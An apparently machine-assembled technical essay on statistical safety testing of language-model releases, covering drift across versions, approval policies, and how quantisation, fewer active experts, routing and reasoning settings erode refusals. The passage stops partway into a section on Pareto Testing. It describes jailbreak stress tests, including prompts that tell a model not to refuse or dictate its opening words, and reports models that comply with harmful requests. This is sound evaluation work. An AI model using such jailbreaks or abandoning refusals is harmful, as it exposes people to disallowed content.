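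Running a formal test for every combination of category and language is unrealistic. Twelve categories in ten languages make 120 tests, and with 90% power for each, an equally safe candidate would pass them all about three times in a million. Raising the power enough would require a large sample in each language. A developer can reserve non-inferiority tests for the most serious categories and the largest groups of users, and use difference tests elsewhere to flag possible problems. It can also sample small languages more heavily. Native speakers should check the translated prompts, because Zhang and colleagues traced some of the most extreme gaps between languages to badly mistranslated requests.

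### Drift across releases

If each release is allowed a violation rate up to 10% above the last, ten releases can multiply the original rate by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. A rate of 50 per 100,000 would become 130, even though every release stayed within the margin. With a 25% margin, the rate could reach about 9.3 times the original.

In drug research, bio-creep is a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials (Beryl and Vach, 2011, *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*). *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes that the margins researchers choose do not prevent this decline. It adds that researchers may set wide margins to avoid the cost of very large trials.

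The rate is unlikely to rise by the full 10% margin with each release, because a candidate that much worse passes only about 2.5% of the time. But candidates that are 5% worse can pass regularly if the samples are large enough, and ten of them in a row would raise the rate by 63%. Such a rise requires candidates that tend to be slightly worse than the incumbent. If candidates were equally likely to be safer or less safe, the tests would reject more of the less safe ones and the rate would tend to fall. A developer that tunes each new configuration for speed or helpfulness until it only just passes would cause the rate to rise over successive releases.

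Poorly run tests speed up drift. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The same thing could happen in a live trial of a language model if the router sent some of the candidate's users to the incumbent.

Evidence of drift in language models is mixed. In the figures from Williams and colleagues, the live rate of disallowed sexual content more than doubled between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. The rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was 24%, so it would have fallen within a 25% margin. Changes in what users asked may explain part of the increase. Several other categories improved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

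Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to two generations of models. Harmful answers became more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5, while the newer Pixtral and Qwen models did modestly better. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less. The size of the changes is doubtful because the published figures conflict: the summary gives a small fall for GPT on text-only prompts, but the rates listed for the two models imply a large rise. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports the opposite trend for GPT and Claude models, whose violation rates fell consistently with release date. The fall was less clear for Gemini and Qwen. Safety can therefore worsen between releases but does not always do so, and the direction of change may depend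 on the test.

### Approval policies for medical software

The most detailed study of the problem is about medical software that learns from new data. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a manufacturer that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic program. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version was acceptable if it was better on one measure and at most 5 percentage points worse on the other.

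The researchers compared six approval policies. In the first simulation below, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. In the second, proposals improved for a while and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement.

| Policy | Rule for a new version | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, ups and downs |
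|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Never approve one | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Approve every one | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Reset | Test against the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | Test against the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Test against every version approved so far, with a limit on errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | As BAC, but proven improvements allow more testing | 77.7% | 79.9% |

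Reset corresponds to the usual practice of comparing a candidate with the current version. Under steady decline, it approved about nine replacements, and both measures ended roughly 7 points below where they started, although each replacement had passed its test. Baseline prevented that decline but did badly in the second simulation. Once the software had improved, it kept accepting versions much worse than the current one because they were still acceptable compared with the first.

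The BAC (bad approval count) policy limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving time window, here to 0.2. Each new proposal uses up part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the proposal leaves the window. A version must be acceptable compared with every approved predecessor, starting with the oldest. As with categories, the tests within one proposal need no further correction because the version must pass all of them. BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) also adds to the allowance when a version proves better than the last benchmark.

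This protection slows improvements. When every proposal was much better than the current version, average sensitivity over the period was 75% under BAC, compared with 77% under Reset and 79% under Blind. Feng and colleagues found that BAC fails when the ranking of versions keeps changing as the patient population changes. In that simulation its average sensitivity was 69%, below the 71% from never updating. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for policies that can handle such shifts. Chatbot users change what they ask from month to month, so this weakness probably matters for language models too.

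### A fixed reference, a ceiling or a total allowance

A developer could prevent increases from compounding by keeping an old configuration as a permanent reference and requiring every candidate's rate to be within 10% of the reference's rate. In drug research, *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, similarly recommends basing margins at least partly on the original comparator's results against placebo.

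This test has the same weakness as Baseline. If the reference has 50 violations per 100,000 and a later release lowers the rate to 20, a candidate with 54 still passes. The developer can prevent this by also testing against the incumbent. If it grades equal samples from the candidate, the incumbent and the reference, the extra test increases the amount of grading by half. Using the safest release so far as the reference is stricter, but a release may look safest partly by luck, so the developer should measure its rate again before relying on it.

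A release can be tested against an absolute ceiling without comparing it to an old configuration. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes a ceiling on the probability of each critical kind of failure, and would compare systems on usefulness and cost only if they are below every ceiling. It also warns that an update can silently change validated behaviour. With a ceiling of 60 per 100,000, ten releases could together raise the rate from 50 to at most 60.

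Deployment simulation predicts absolute levels less accurately than changes, which makes a ceiling hard to check before release. A developer can forecast the new model's rate by applying the simulated change to the incumbent's live rate. If the live rate is 50 and the simulation predicts an 8% rise, the forecast is 54. After release, the developer can check the forecast against the new live rate.

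The developer could also set a total allowance, such as a 25% increase over two years, and let each release use part of it. After one increase of 10%, a further 13.6% remains, and after a second only about 3.3%. This gives the developer some freedom over when to accept a worse rate. (BAC's allowance is different because it limits wrong decisions and not the violations themselves.)

Adding up the estimated increases would also add up their errors, so it is better to compare each candidate directly with the configuration in service at the start of the period. The total allowance is then a 25% margin over that fixed reference. The developer has to decide whether an improvement restores the allowance. If it does, a release that cuts violations from 50 to 20 lets later releases undo the whole gain. The developer can avoid this by moving the reference to the safer release.

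For most categories, it seems best to combine a margin against the incumbent, which limits sudden increases, with a tighter total limit against a fixed reference, which limits gradual ones. The most serious categories still need a strict ceiling on hard prompts.

### When the policy, grader or test set changes

A fixed reference is useful only if the developer measures it the same way as the candidate. Policies, graders and prompts change over a series of models. For example, OpenAI merged its harassment category into hate.

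Mitra's study shows how misleading a mixed comparison can be. The paper's first version counted every non-refusal as a successful attack, while the November 2026 revision counts only non-refusals graded as harmful.

| Definition of a successful attack | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer that is not a refusal | 45.5% | 68.7% |
| A harmful answer that is not a refusal | 19.0% | 33.7% |

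The rate rises under both definitions, but comparing the old figure for Gemma 2 with the new one for Gemma 3 would show a fall from 45.5% to 33.7%. The rate also depends on the grader. When Mitra had a larger model check 46 answers that the original grader had labelled harmful, the larger model agreed on 34.

Other parts of an evaluation can change even when the prompts stay the same. Ford and colleagues used the same prompts in both rounds, but 17 people rated the first round and 12 the second. Their main statistical model allowed for differences between raters. Old prompts can also favour new models if the developer built those prompts from the reference model's failures.

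The developer can rerun the reference model on current prompts with the current grader, as OpenAI does with earlier models. OpenAI's comparison values come from the latest versions of those models, so an old name in the table may refer to an updated model. Those values are suitable for comparing a new release with what users have now. To measure drift, the developer needs a frozen copy of the original configuration, including its system prompt, router and filters. That copy is harder to keep running than the weights alone.

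If a frozen copy is not available, the developer can link the old and new measurements, much as statisticians link price indices when the basket of goods changes. The developer measures one model with both methods, then multiplies the ratio of rates up to that model under the old method by the ratio after it under the new one. For example, a 15% rise followed by an 8% rise gives a total rise of about 24% (1.15 × 1.08). This assumes that both methods would find the same relative change, but they often don't. Between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, the rate rose by about 51% under Mitra's old definition and 77% under the new one.

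If only the policy or the grader changes, the developer can regrade the reference model's stored responses without running the model again. New prompts need new responses, so the developer should collect these before retiring the reference model.

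## When a cheaper or faster configuration needs its own safety test

Many releases change only how cheaply or quickly a model runs. Under launch pressure, a developer may assume that such a release has the same disallowed-content rate as the incumbent and skip the safety tests. That assumption is sound if the change leaves every answer the same. Potraghloo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on their modified serving software with the speed-up switched off. The model gave exactly the same responses to 944 harmful prompts as it had without the modified software, so there was no safety difference to test.

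Most changes that make a model cheaper or faster to run alter at least some of its answers. Ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to whether the model still refuses when it should, because they contain few requests that it should refuse. A refusal also depends heavily on the first few words of the answer, since a model that begins by declining usually goes on to decline. A small change can alter those words without making the model noticeably worse at mathematics.

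### Fewer active experts

Running fewer experts in a mixture-of-experts model often takes only a one-line change to the server's settings. Potraghloo and colleagues tested this on nine models and timed six of them. With about two-thirds of the usual experts, those six generated text 15 to 28% faster when the server handled eight requests at once. With 128 requests, four of the six gained at most 5%, because that many requests together use nearly every expert anyway.

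The researchers gave 472 plainly worded harmful requests to Qwen3-30B, which normally uses 8 experts. The table also includes the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and uses an invented margin of one percentage point.

| Active experts | Violation rate | Increase in points (95% interval) | p-value | One-point margin | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.27% | | | | 92.7% |
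| 6 | 1.27% | 0.00 (−0.64 to 0.64) | 1.0 | passes | 92.0% |
| 4 | 2.54% | 1.27 (0.00 to 2.54) | 0.109 | fails | 84.5% |
| 2 | 31.57% | 30.30 (26.06 to 34.75) | below 0.001 | fails | 3.1% |

With 6 experts, one answer became harmful and one became safe, the same as when the researchers reran the original model with the prompts in a different order. This version passed more narrowly than the table suggests. The published intervals come from resampling the prompts, whereas Tango's method puts the upper end just below one point, and one more harmful answer would have made this version fail.

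With 4 experts, eight answers became harmful and two became safe. The difference is not significant, so a developer that looked only for significant regressions would release this version. But the observed violation rate doubled, and the interval includes an increase of 2.5 points, so the version fails the non-inferiority test. The sample is small for such a tight margin. A configuration exactly as safe as the original that changed labels as often as this one did would need about 1,700 prompts for an 80% chance of passing.

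The result with 2 experts is less alarming than it looks, because 67 of the 147 answers that became "harmful" were mostly repetition and a second grader found an increase of only about 1.5 points. The model's mathematics score shows that it had largely stopped working, so any developer would have rejected it on quality.

Qwen1.5-MoE is a better example of a hidden loss. When the researchers cut its experts from 4 to 3, its harmful-answer rate on plain requests did not change overall, and its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by only 0.6 points. It also refused fewer harmless requests, 18.8% instead of 24.0%, which would look like an improvement. But its harmful-answer rate rose by 18.4 points under the jailbreak that tells it not to refuse. Human reviewers who counted only clearly harmful answers put the rise at 13.6 points.

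Among the nine models, two others had significant rises under that jailbreak with about two-thirds of their experts: 9.5 points for OLMoE and 6.6 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Qwen3 and Moonlight became safer. A developer therefore can't apply one model's result to another.

### Where the refusals were lost

On Qwen1.5, 92 of the 101 answers that became harmful with fewer experts already differed from the original answers at the first generated token. Using fewer experts only to read the prompt and write that first token reproduced 91% of the rise in harmful answers on Qwen1.5 and 62% on OLMoE. The researchers also found that using fewer experts shifted the model's internal state along a direction associated with refusing. Reversing the shift removed most of the first-token effect on both models.

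Part of the cause is that some models do not rescale the remaining experts' contributions to make up for the missing ones. All five models that do not rescale became significantly less safe under the jailbreak at some number of experts. Of the four that do, only Qwen3 became significantly less safe, and only with 2 experts. This could help a developer decide what to test first, but it cannot replace a test, because Ling-lite rescales and its harmful-answer rate still rose by 6.8 points under a different jailbreak.

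The researchers' repair, SafeStart, runs every expert while the model reads the prompt and writes the first eight tokens, then uses fewer. Under the original jailbreak, it reduced the changes on the three affected models to between −0.6 and +1.3 points. It kept at least 85% of the writing-speed gain at batches of 8 and 32 requests. With about half the experts, the three models wrote 38 to 44% faster than the originals.

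The repair can still fail when the decision to comply comes later or when the user dictates the opening words. On Ling-lite, a jailbreak that dictated the opening words raised harmful answers by 12.5 points with SafeStart and by 6.8 without it. The gap between those two figures was not significant after correction for the researchers' 40 comparisons, but the rise over the original model was. A repaired configuration therefore needs its own test too. Potraghloo and colleagues estimate that running and grading 1,416 requests takes minutes on one graphics processor.

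### Lower numerical precision

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer digits. A 4-bit copy allows each weight sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the original's space. Quantisation methods commonly try to keep the model's internal outputs close to the original's. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) argues that this objective does not detect when a refusal is lost. A copy can therefore predict ordinary text almost as well as the original and still answer requests that the original refused.

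Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and precision across six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, at least one quality measure looked reassuring while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. The table gives four examples, with quality measured by BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference text.

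| Model and method | Change in BERTScore, points | Change in refusals, points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

All of the dangerous combinations were still classed as dangerous after a second grader relabelled 11,470 answers. But both graders were language models, and the results may not apply to much larger models or to quantisation that a developer has tuned for safety. Kadadekar also tried four kinds of internal measurement, but none reliably identified the dangerous copies. A score based on changes in how refusals begin did flag all nine, but Kadadekar had calibrated it on the same data. A developer might use it to decide which copies to test first.

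Refusals may fall after quantisation because of the particular rounding errors, or because any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Kaya (2026) separated the two explanations in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, a pre-registered study of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each model answered the same prompts at its original precision and in 4-bit form. An 8-bit copy, which predicts text almost exactly as well as the original, showed how much the results vary when the model has barely changed. The labels given to its answers differed from the original's on 3 to 10% of prompts, but the overall rate of harmful answers changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points.

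The 4-bit copies changed in opposite directions. When Kaya supplied a compliant opening to each reply, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of 562 requests, up from 18.0% for the original. Kaya also hand-labelled a sample of the replies without seeing which version wrote each one, and estimated a larger rise of 19.4 points (interval 6 to 33). On 400 jailbreak prompts without a supplied opening, the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8%, down from 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so better recognition of harm doesn't fully explain the drop.

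Kaya then disturbed the original weights by the same amount without quantising them. Shuffled or random errors sometimes raised compliance with jailbreak prompts and sometimes lowered it, with an average effect near zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding error reversed the effect, and enlarging the error made the effect proportionally larger, so the particular rounding errors were responsible. Halving the error barely changed Llama's ability to predict text, but its compliance still fell by 5.8 points. A developer can't rely on the number of bits or a standard quality score to predict how quantisation will change compliance.

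Kaya's results also show how equivalence and non-inferiority can differ. For Qwen3-4B with a supplied opening, the human labels gave a 90% interval from 10.8 points lower to 0.3 points higher. With Kaya's five-point margin, that interval is too wide to show equivalence but would show non-inferiority, because only its lower end falls outside the margin. Llama's interval ran from 9.1 points lower to 10.7 points higher, so its copy would fail a non-inferiority test even though the estimated change was only 0.7 points.

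In both studies, one popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed refusals relatively little. Kaya tested it on the two models that other 4-bit copies had affected and found no shift. Kadadekar found changes of at most 2.7 points across six models, which could still exceed a one-point margin. The results for Llama 3.2 3B are harder to generalise. Kaya's default 4-bit copy complied less often with jailbreaks, while Kadadekar's AWQ copy refused far fewer harmful requests. The methods and prompts differed, so a test of one 4-bit copy is weak evidence about another.

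In the SafeStart experiments, a 4-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with 3 experts, but its rate of harmful answers under the same jailbreak was 8.5 points lower. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that instruction-following, refusals and compliance with deceptive prompts deteriorated independently at 4 bits. A passing score on one measure therefore doesn't show that a model would pass on the others.

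A server can also lower the precision of its cache, which stores calculations so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new word. Potraghloo and colleagues cite evidence that compressing the cache can remove refusals while reducing accuracy only slightly. One of the studies they cite, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), tracks which individual prompts flip from refusal to compliance, because an average can hide these changes. Its 1,894 prompts include harmless ones to detect over-refusal.

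### Pruning and distillation

Pruning deletes weights or whole parts of a model that seem to contribute little. If the developer decides what to delete by running ordinary text through the model, the parts needed for refusals may look unimportant. Potraghloo and colleagues cite research finding that refusals in mixture-of-experts models depend on a few experts, and that removing these leaves accuracy largely intact. They also cite work reporting that pruning made models more resistant to jailbreaks, so it is hard to predict whether pruning will make a model more or less safe. They tried pruning too, but left the results out of their comparison because accuracy fell so much.

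Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the answers of a larger one. The student may learn the skills in the training data without learning when to refuse. If 1 in 1,000 training prompts calls for a refusal, a student that never refuses could still match the larger model on 99.9% of the prompts. Even a student that copies those refusals may fail to recognize the same request when a user disguises it. Because its weights differ from the larger model's, the student needs the full set of safety tests for a new model.

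### Less reasoning, shorter prompts and smaller models

OpenAI states in its GPT-5 card that reasoning helps its models follow safety policies. With less reasoning, a model has fewer chances to detect that an innocent-looking request is part of something harmful. Scores on easy benchmark questions may not change, because those questions need little reasoning. More reasoning could also make a harmful answer more detailed, so the highest setting isn't necessarily the safest. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.1 with and without extended thinking were too close to show which is safer.

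Shortening the system prompt saves processing on every conversation, but the deleted text may include a rule about self-harm or younger users, or an instruction that affects refusals indirectly by changing the model's tone. A benchmark run without the product's system prompt can't detect the effect of deleting either one. OpenAI considers system prompts less influential than further training, which makes a large change less likely but doesn't rule one out. The test has to use the exact prompt that will be used in the product and include long conversations, because an instruction may matter more after many turns.

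Routing can change the disallowed-content rate even if every model stays the same. In OpenAI's tests of known jailbreaks, GPT-5's reasoning model gave unsafe answers to 0.5% of prompts about non-violent crime, while its faster main model did so for 6.6%. If a developer who sent all such requests to the reasoning model moved a random tenth of them to the main model, the rate would rise from 0.5% to about 1.1%. A router that judges difficulty by length might well send short harmful requests to the weaker model. OpenAI also moved users to smaller models when they reached their usage limits, so heavy users could face a different rate from everyone else.

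### The dispute over Pro models

A configuration that uses more computation also raises the question of whether another configuration's safety results apply to it. GPT-5's Pro version, gpt-5-thinking-pro, is gpt-5-thinking with extra parallel computation while it answers. OpenAI judged gpt-5-thinking's safety results to be "strong proxies" for the Pro version's and did not rerun those evaluations. It did measure the Pro version's biological capabilities, because the extra computation could raise its scores and gpt-5-thinking was already near a risk threshold.

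Critics objected when OpenAI released a later Pro model, based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, without publishing separate safety evaluations for it. Others replied that Pro models seem to use the same weights as the ordinary models, with added software that produces several lines of reasoning and selects the best. They argued that if the underlying model is safe even when someone builds malicious software around it, OpenAI's own additions should be safe too. OpenAI had taken a similar position on o3-pro, referring readers to the o3 system card because the underlying model was the same. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that system cards exist because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He argued that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should have said so. The GPT-5 card does give that explanation for its everyday safety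 tests.

Shared weights are good evidence of similar behaviour, but the selection step can still change the rate. Suppose a system writes eight answers, each with an independent 1% chance of breaking the policy. If it selects one at random, the rate stays at 1%. If it always selects a violating answer when there is one, because it looks more complete, the rate rises to 7.7%. If it avoids violations where possible, the rate falls almost to zero. Real answers to the same prompt are not independent, and if the model refuses a request every time, the selector has no harmful answer to choose. OpenAI's proxy is therefore most convincing for plainly harmful requests and weakest for borderline ones, where the eight answers may differ.

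A developer could check the proxy by running both versions on borderline prompts. Outsiders can only approximate this, by querying the ordinary model several times and asking another model to pick the best answer. They also can't tell whether OpenAI ran further tests that it didn't publish. For severe risks, similar refusal rates would not be enough, because each harmful answer from a more capable system can be more useful.

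### The minimum test for each change

The table summarizes the evidence and reasoning above and is not a published standard. Except in the first row, each test needs a margin fixed beforehand, a check on over-refusal, and separate results for the most serious categories. If both versions can answer the same prompts, the developer should use a paired test.

| Change | How refusals could change | Minimum safety test |
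|---|---|---|
| Faster software meant to give identical answers | A fault alters the answers | Compare the text of both versions' answers, and test for non-inferiority if they differ |
| Lower numerical precision | Rounding errors tip the choice between refusing and complying | Test each quantised copy against its original on plain requests and jailbreaks, and rerun the original to measure noise |
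| Fewer active experts | The model loses part of its computation when it decides how to begin | Test the exact number of experts and the serving method, using several kinds of jailbreak |
| Pruning | The developer deletes parts that refusals depend on | Test the pruned model on plain requests and jailbreaks in every category |
| Distillation | The student learns skills without the limits on their use | Run the full safety tests for a new model, including a representative-traffic estimate |
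| Lower reasoning effort | The model has fewer chances to recognise a disguised request | Test the lowest setting and the most used one, and any other setting with a different safety record |
| Shorter system prompt | The model loses a safety rule or changes its tone | Test the exact new prompt, including in long conversations and with younger users' settings |
| Routing to a smaller model | More harmful requests reach a model that handles them worse | Test the smaller model by itself, then the whole system on representative traffic |
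| Several attempts with one selected | The selector favours fuller answers that break the policy | Test borderline requests with the selector running, and measure dangerous capabilities separately |

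## When one configuration is better on safety, quality, cost and latency

A cheaper configuration that passes its safety test isn't necessarily better, since it may give worse answers or take longer. If the developer knew every true value, it could check whether one configuration dominates another, meaning that it is no worse on any criterion and better on at least one. In the earlier table of four configurations, C has 71 quality points and 45 violations per 100,000 responses, while A has 70 points and 50 violations, so C dominates A. B has higher quality than A but also more violations, so neither dominates the other. A configuration is undominated, or Pareto optimal, if no other on the list dominates it. The undominated configurations form the Pareto front, which in that table consists of B, C and D.

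If one configuration dominates another, meaning it is better on all four criteria, we can choose it without deciding how many quality points would offset a violation. But often neither configuration dominates. If the criteria are independent and each configuration is equally likely to be better on each one, the chance that one dominates the other is only 1 in 8.

### Dominance between noisy estimates

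A developer has only estimates, so a zero margin on every criterion would block nearly every candidate that is only as good as the incumbent. A more workable definition of "better" requires the candidate to be non-inferior on every criterion and superior on at least one. Medical statisticians use the same definition for trials that measure several outcomes, such as pain relief and side effects.

Under Spotify's rule, the developer would run each non-inferiority test at the full 2.5% error rate. With three criteria on which the candidate could prove superior, the developer would divide the 2.5% among the three superiority tests, running each at about 0.8%.

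This definition is looser than true dominance and can let two configurations each beat the other. Suppose X has 72 quality points and 54 violations per 100,000, Y has 71 points and 50 violations, and the margins are 2 points and 5 violations. With large enough samples, X is superior on quality and non-inferior on violations, while Y is superior on violations and non-inferior on quality. Each therefore beats the other, and the developer could swap them indefinitely. The developer can prevent this by counting a gain only when it exceeds the margin for that criterion. Neither gain does in this example, so the incumbent stays in service. With three or more criteria, a longer chain of replacements can still lead back to the start, so a fixed reference configuration is useful here too.

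### Why safety gets the stricter margin

How strict a margin is depends more on the harm it allows than on its percentage size. A margin of 2 points on a quality index of 70 is under 3%, and a margin of 12.5 violations on a rate of 50 is 25%, but the safety margin can still be stricter if each violation does far more damage than a slightly worse answer. A user who gets a slightly worse answer can often ask again or switch to another model, and may be paying less, while someone harmed by another user's request has none of these options or savings. The developer can also demand stronger evidence on safety, for example by allowing a 2.5% error rate in the safety test and 5% in the quality test.

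Abbas and colleagues separate failures that have a defensible price from those that don't. A refund issued by mistake has a defensible price, so they add its expected cost to the cost of running the system. A severe clinical error or a leak of sensitive personal data can only be ranked by severity, and adding a severity score to a sum of money would give a number with no meaningful unit. The framework instead sets ceilings on the probability of such failures.

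This division differs from the usual one between safety and quality. Dangerous medical advice often counts as a quality failure, but it belongs with the severe harms. A developer with a loose margin on its quality index should therefore take serious medical errors out of the index and test them separately.

### Cost per completed task and the slowest replies

Token prices are a poor measure of cost because configurations use different numbers of tokens and fail at different rates. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who argued that buyers really want to know the price per task. Astra's high token prices gave him an interest in saying so, but his point is sound.

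OpenAI charges the same token rates at every reasoning level unless it states otherwise, so a higher level costs more only because the model writes more tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million tokens of new input, $0.10 per million of cached input (text the servers have already processed) and $10 per million of output. A task with 20,000 new tokens, 100,000 cached tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs $0.04 + $0.01 + $0.05, or $0.10. If a higher reasoning level raises the output to 20,000 tokens, the task costs $0.25.

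If the $0.10 configuration completes half of its tasks, and a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, each completed task costs $0.20. Abbas and colleagues also include the cost of human review and any damage from failures that can be priced. They warn against relying on cost per completed task alone. In their example, one system answers 20% of requests correctly at $0.01 per request, and another answers 90% correctly at $0.10. The first costs $0.05 per correct answer and the second about $0.11. But if a correct answer is worth $1, the net value per request is $0.19 for the first system and $0.80 for the second. A developer that compares cost per completed task should therefore also require a minimum completion rate.

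Average latency, the average delay before a user has the answer, doesn't show how slow the slowest replies are. If 90% of replies take 2 seconds and 10% take 30, the average is 4.8 seconds. The 95th-percentile delay, which at most 5% of replies exceed, is 30 seconds and better reflects users' annoyance. It is also easy to estimate, since with 10,000 independent replies the sample's 95th percentile will usually lie between the true 94.6th and 95.4th percentiles.

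The developer can treat cost and latency as budgets or as objectives. Under a latency budget of 20 seconds, a configuration that takes 5 seconds counts the same as one that takes 19. If latency is an objective, every second saved counts. Budgets suit a voice assistant that becomes useless beyond a certain delay, while objectives suit a service whose users keep benefiting from more speed. A developer can also use both, as in the example below.

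A tight latency budget can weaken safety. Abbas and colleagues point out that a system near the limit of its hardware may handle heavy load by reading less of the conversation or turning off a checking step. The safety test should therefore include busy periods.

### Five reasoning efforts compared

Developers can often choose between several configurations of one model. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists six reasoning efforts, from "none" to "max". The invented example below has five configurations of the same new model.

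The developer has set its margins in advance at 12.5 violations per 100,000 responses and 2 quality points, and its budgets at $0.30 per completed task and a 95th-percentile latency of 20 seconds. It grades a million responses from each configuration. We assume for simplicity that quality, cost and latency are known exactly.

| Configuration | Violations in a million | Upper limit for the increase, per 100,000 | Quality | Cost per completed task | 95th-percentile delay |
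|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 500 | | 70 | $0.25 | 12 s |
| Minimal effort | 640 | 20.6 | 70 | $0.08 | 3 s |
| Low | 530 | 9.3 | 71 | $0.14 | 6 s |
| Medium | 480 | 4.1 | 75 | $0.22 | 11 s |
| High | 470 | 3.1 | 75 | $0.28 | 16 s |
| Maximum | 460 | 2.1 | 78 | $0.55 | 45 s |

1. **Safety.** Minimal effort fails, because the upper limit for its increase is above 12.5.
2. **Budgets.** Maximum effort is over both budgets, so the developer removes it despite its having the best quality and the fewest violations.
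3. **Dominance.** High effort had 10 fewer violations than medium, so on the raw figures neither dominates the other. But the upper limit for medium's increase over high is about 7 per 100,000, which makes medium non-inferior. Medium has the same quality, costs less and is faster, so the developer removes high.
4. **Choice.** Low and medium remain, and both beat the incumbent. Medium has 4 more quality points, and low costs $0.08 less and is 5 seconds faster.

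Only the last step needs a judgement about what quality is worth. If the developer ignores the delay, it should choose medium when a quality point is worth more than $0.02 per task. A weighted sum is fairly harmless at this stage because both configurations have met the safety limit. The developer could also let users choose between the two.

### What an average does to the same five

Suppose the developer instead averages four scores out of 100, for quality, safety, cost and speed. The safety score is the percentage of safe responses. The cost score falls from 100 for a free task to 0 for one that costs $0.60, and the speed score falls from 100 for no delay to 0 for a one-minute delay.

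Minimal effort, which failed the safety test, ranks first with a score of 87.9. Low effort scores 84.4, medium 80.0, high 75.4 and maximum 52.8. Safety barely affects the ranking because more than 99.9% of responses are safe in all five configurations. If the violation rate at minimal effort were a hundred times as high, at 6.4% of responses, it would still rank first with 86.3.

Rescaling safety so that the worst configuration gets 0 and the best gets 100 puts medium effort first, but the ranking then depends on which configurations are included. If someone adds a sixth configuration with 6,000 violations per million, the other five all score above 96 on safety and minimal effort wins again, even though nobody would release the sixth. A fixed margin against the incumbent avoids this problem.

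### The luck of the best candidate

Testing several configurations gives the developer several chances to approve a bad one. If five configurations are all exactly at the safety margin and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 12%. With 20 configurations it is about 40%. Comparisons against one shared incumbent sample are not quite independent, but the chance still rises with the number of configurations.

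The best-looking candidate also tends to look better than it is. Suppose 20 configurations all have a true rate of 50 per 100,000 and the developer grades 100,000 responses from each. The lowest of the 20 observed rates will average about 37 per 100,000. A developer that picks this configuration and quotes its observed rate would be claiming a 26% improvement when there was none.

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a general remedy in *Learn then Test* (2021). For a model release, it works like this:

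1. The developer finishes training and lists the configurations it might use, such as every combination of a few settings.
2. For each one, the null hypothesis is that its true rate is above the limit.
3. The developer grades a sample and calculates a p-value for each configuration.
4. It applies a correction that keeps the chance of approving even one bad configuration at or below a chosen level, δ.
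5. It releases whichever approved configuration it likes best.

The guarantee covers all the approved configurations together, so picking the most attractive one can't break it. In symbols, if Qᵢ is the true value of risk i for the chosen configuration and αᵢ is its limit, then

P(Qᵢ ≤ αᵢ for every i) ≥ 1 − δ.

With several limits, a configuration's p-value is the largest of its p-values for the separate risks, so it has to meet every limit.

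According to the tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), this kind of risk control works regardless of the original model's quality or the data's distribution. But it requires independent examples from the same population as later use. Several replies from one conversation are not independent, and if what users ask changes, the examples no longer come from the same population.

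The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for step 4, divides δ by the number of configurations. With δ at 2.5% and five configurations, each needs a p-value below 0.5%. This threshold becomes very strict as the list grows.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the division. The developer tests the configurations in a set order, each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. To approve any bad configuration, it has to approve the first bad one in the order, and the chance of that is at most δ. For the configurations in the table, a developer might start with maximum effort, expecting it to be safest, and work down. The first four configurations would pass and minimal effort would fail. If it started with minimal effort instead, it would stop at once and approve nothing. The developer mustn't use the test results to choose the order.

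### Pareto Testing

Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, use one part of the data to choose the list and the order, and the rest to run the tests:

1. Split the graded data into two parts.
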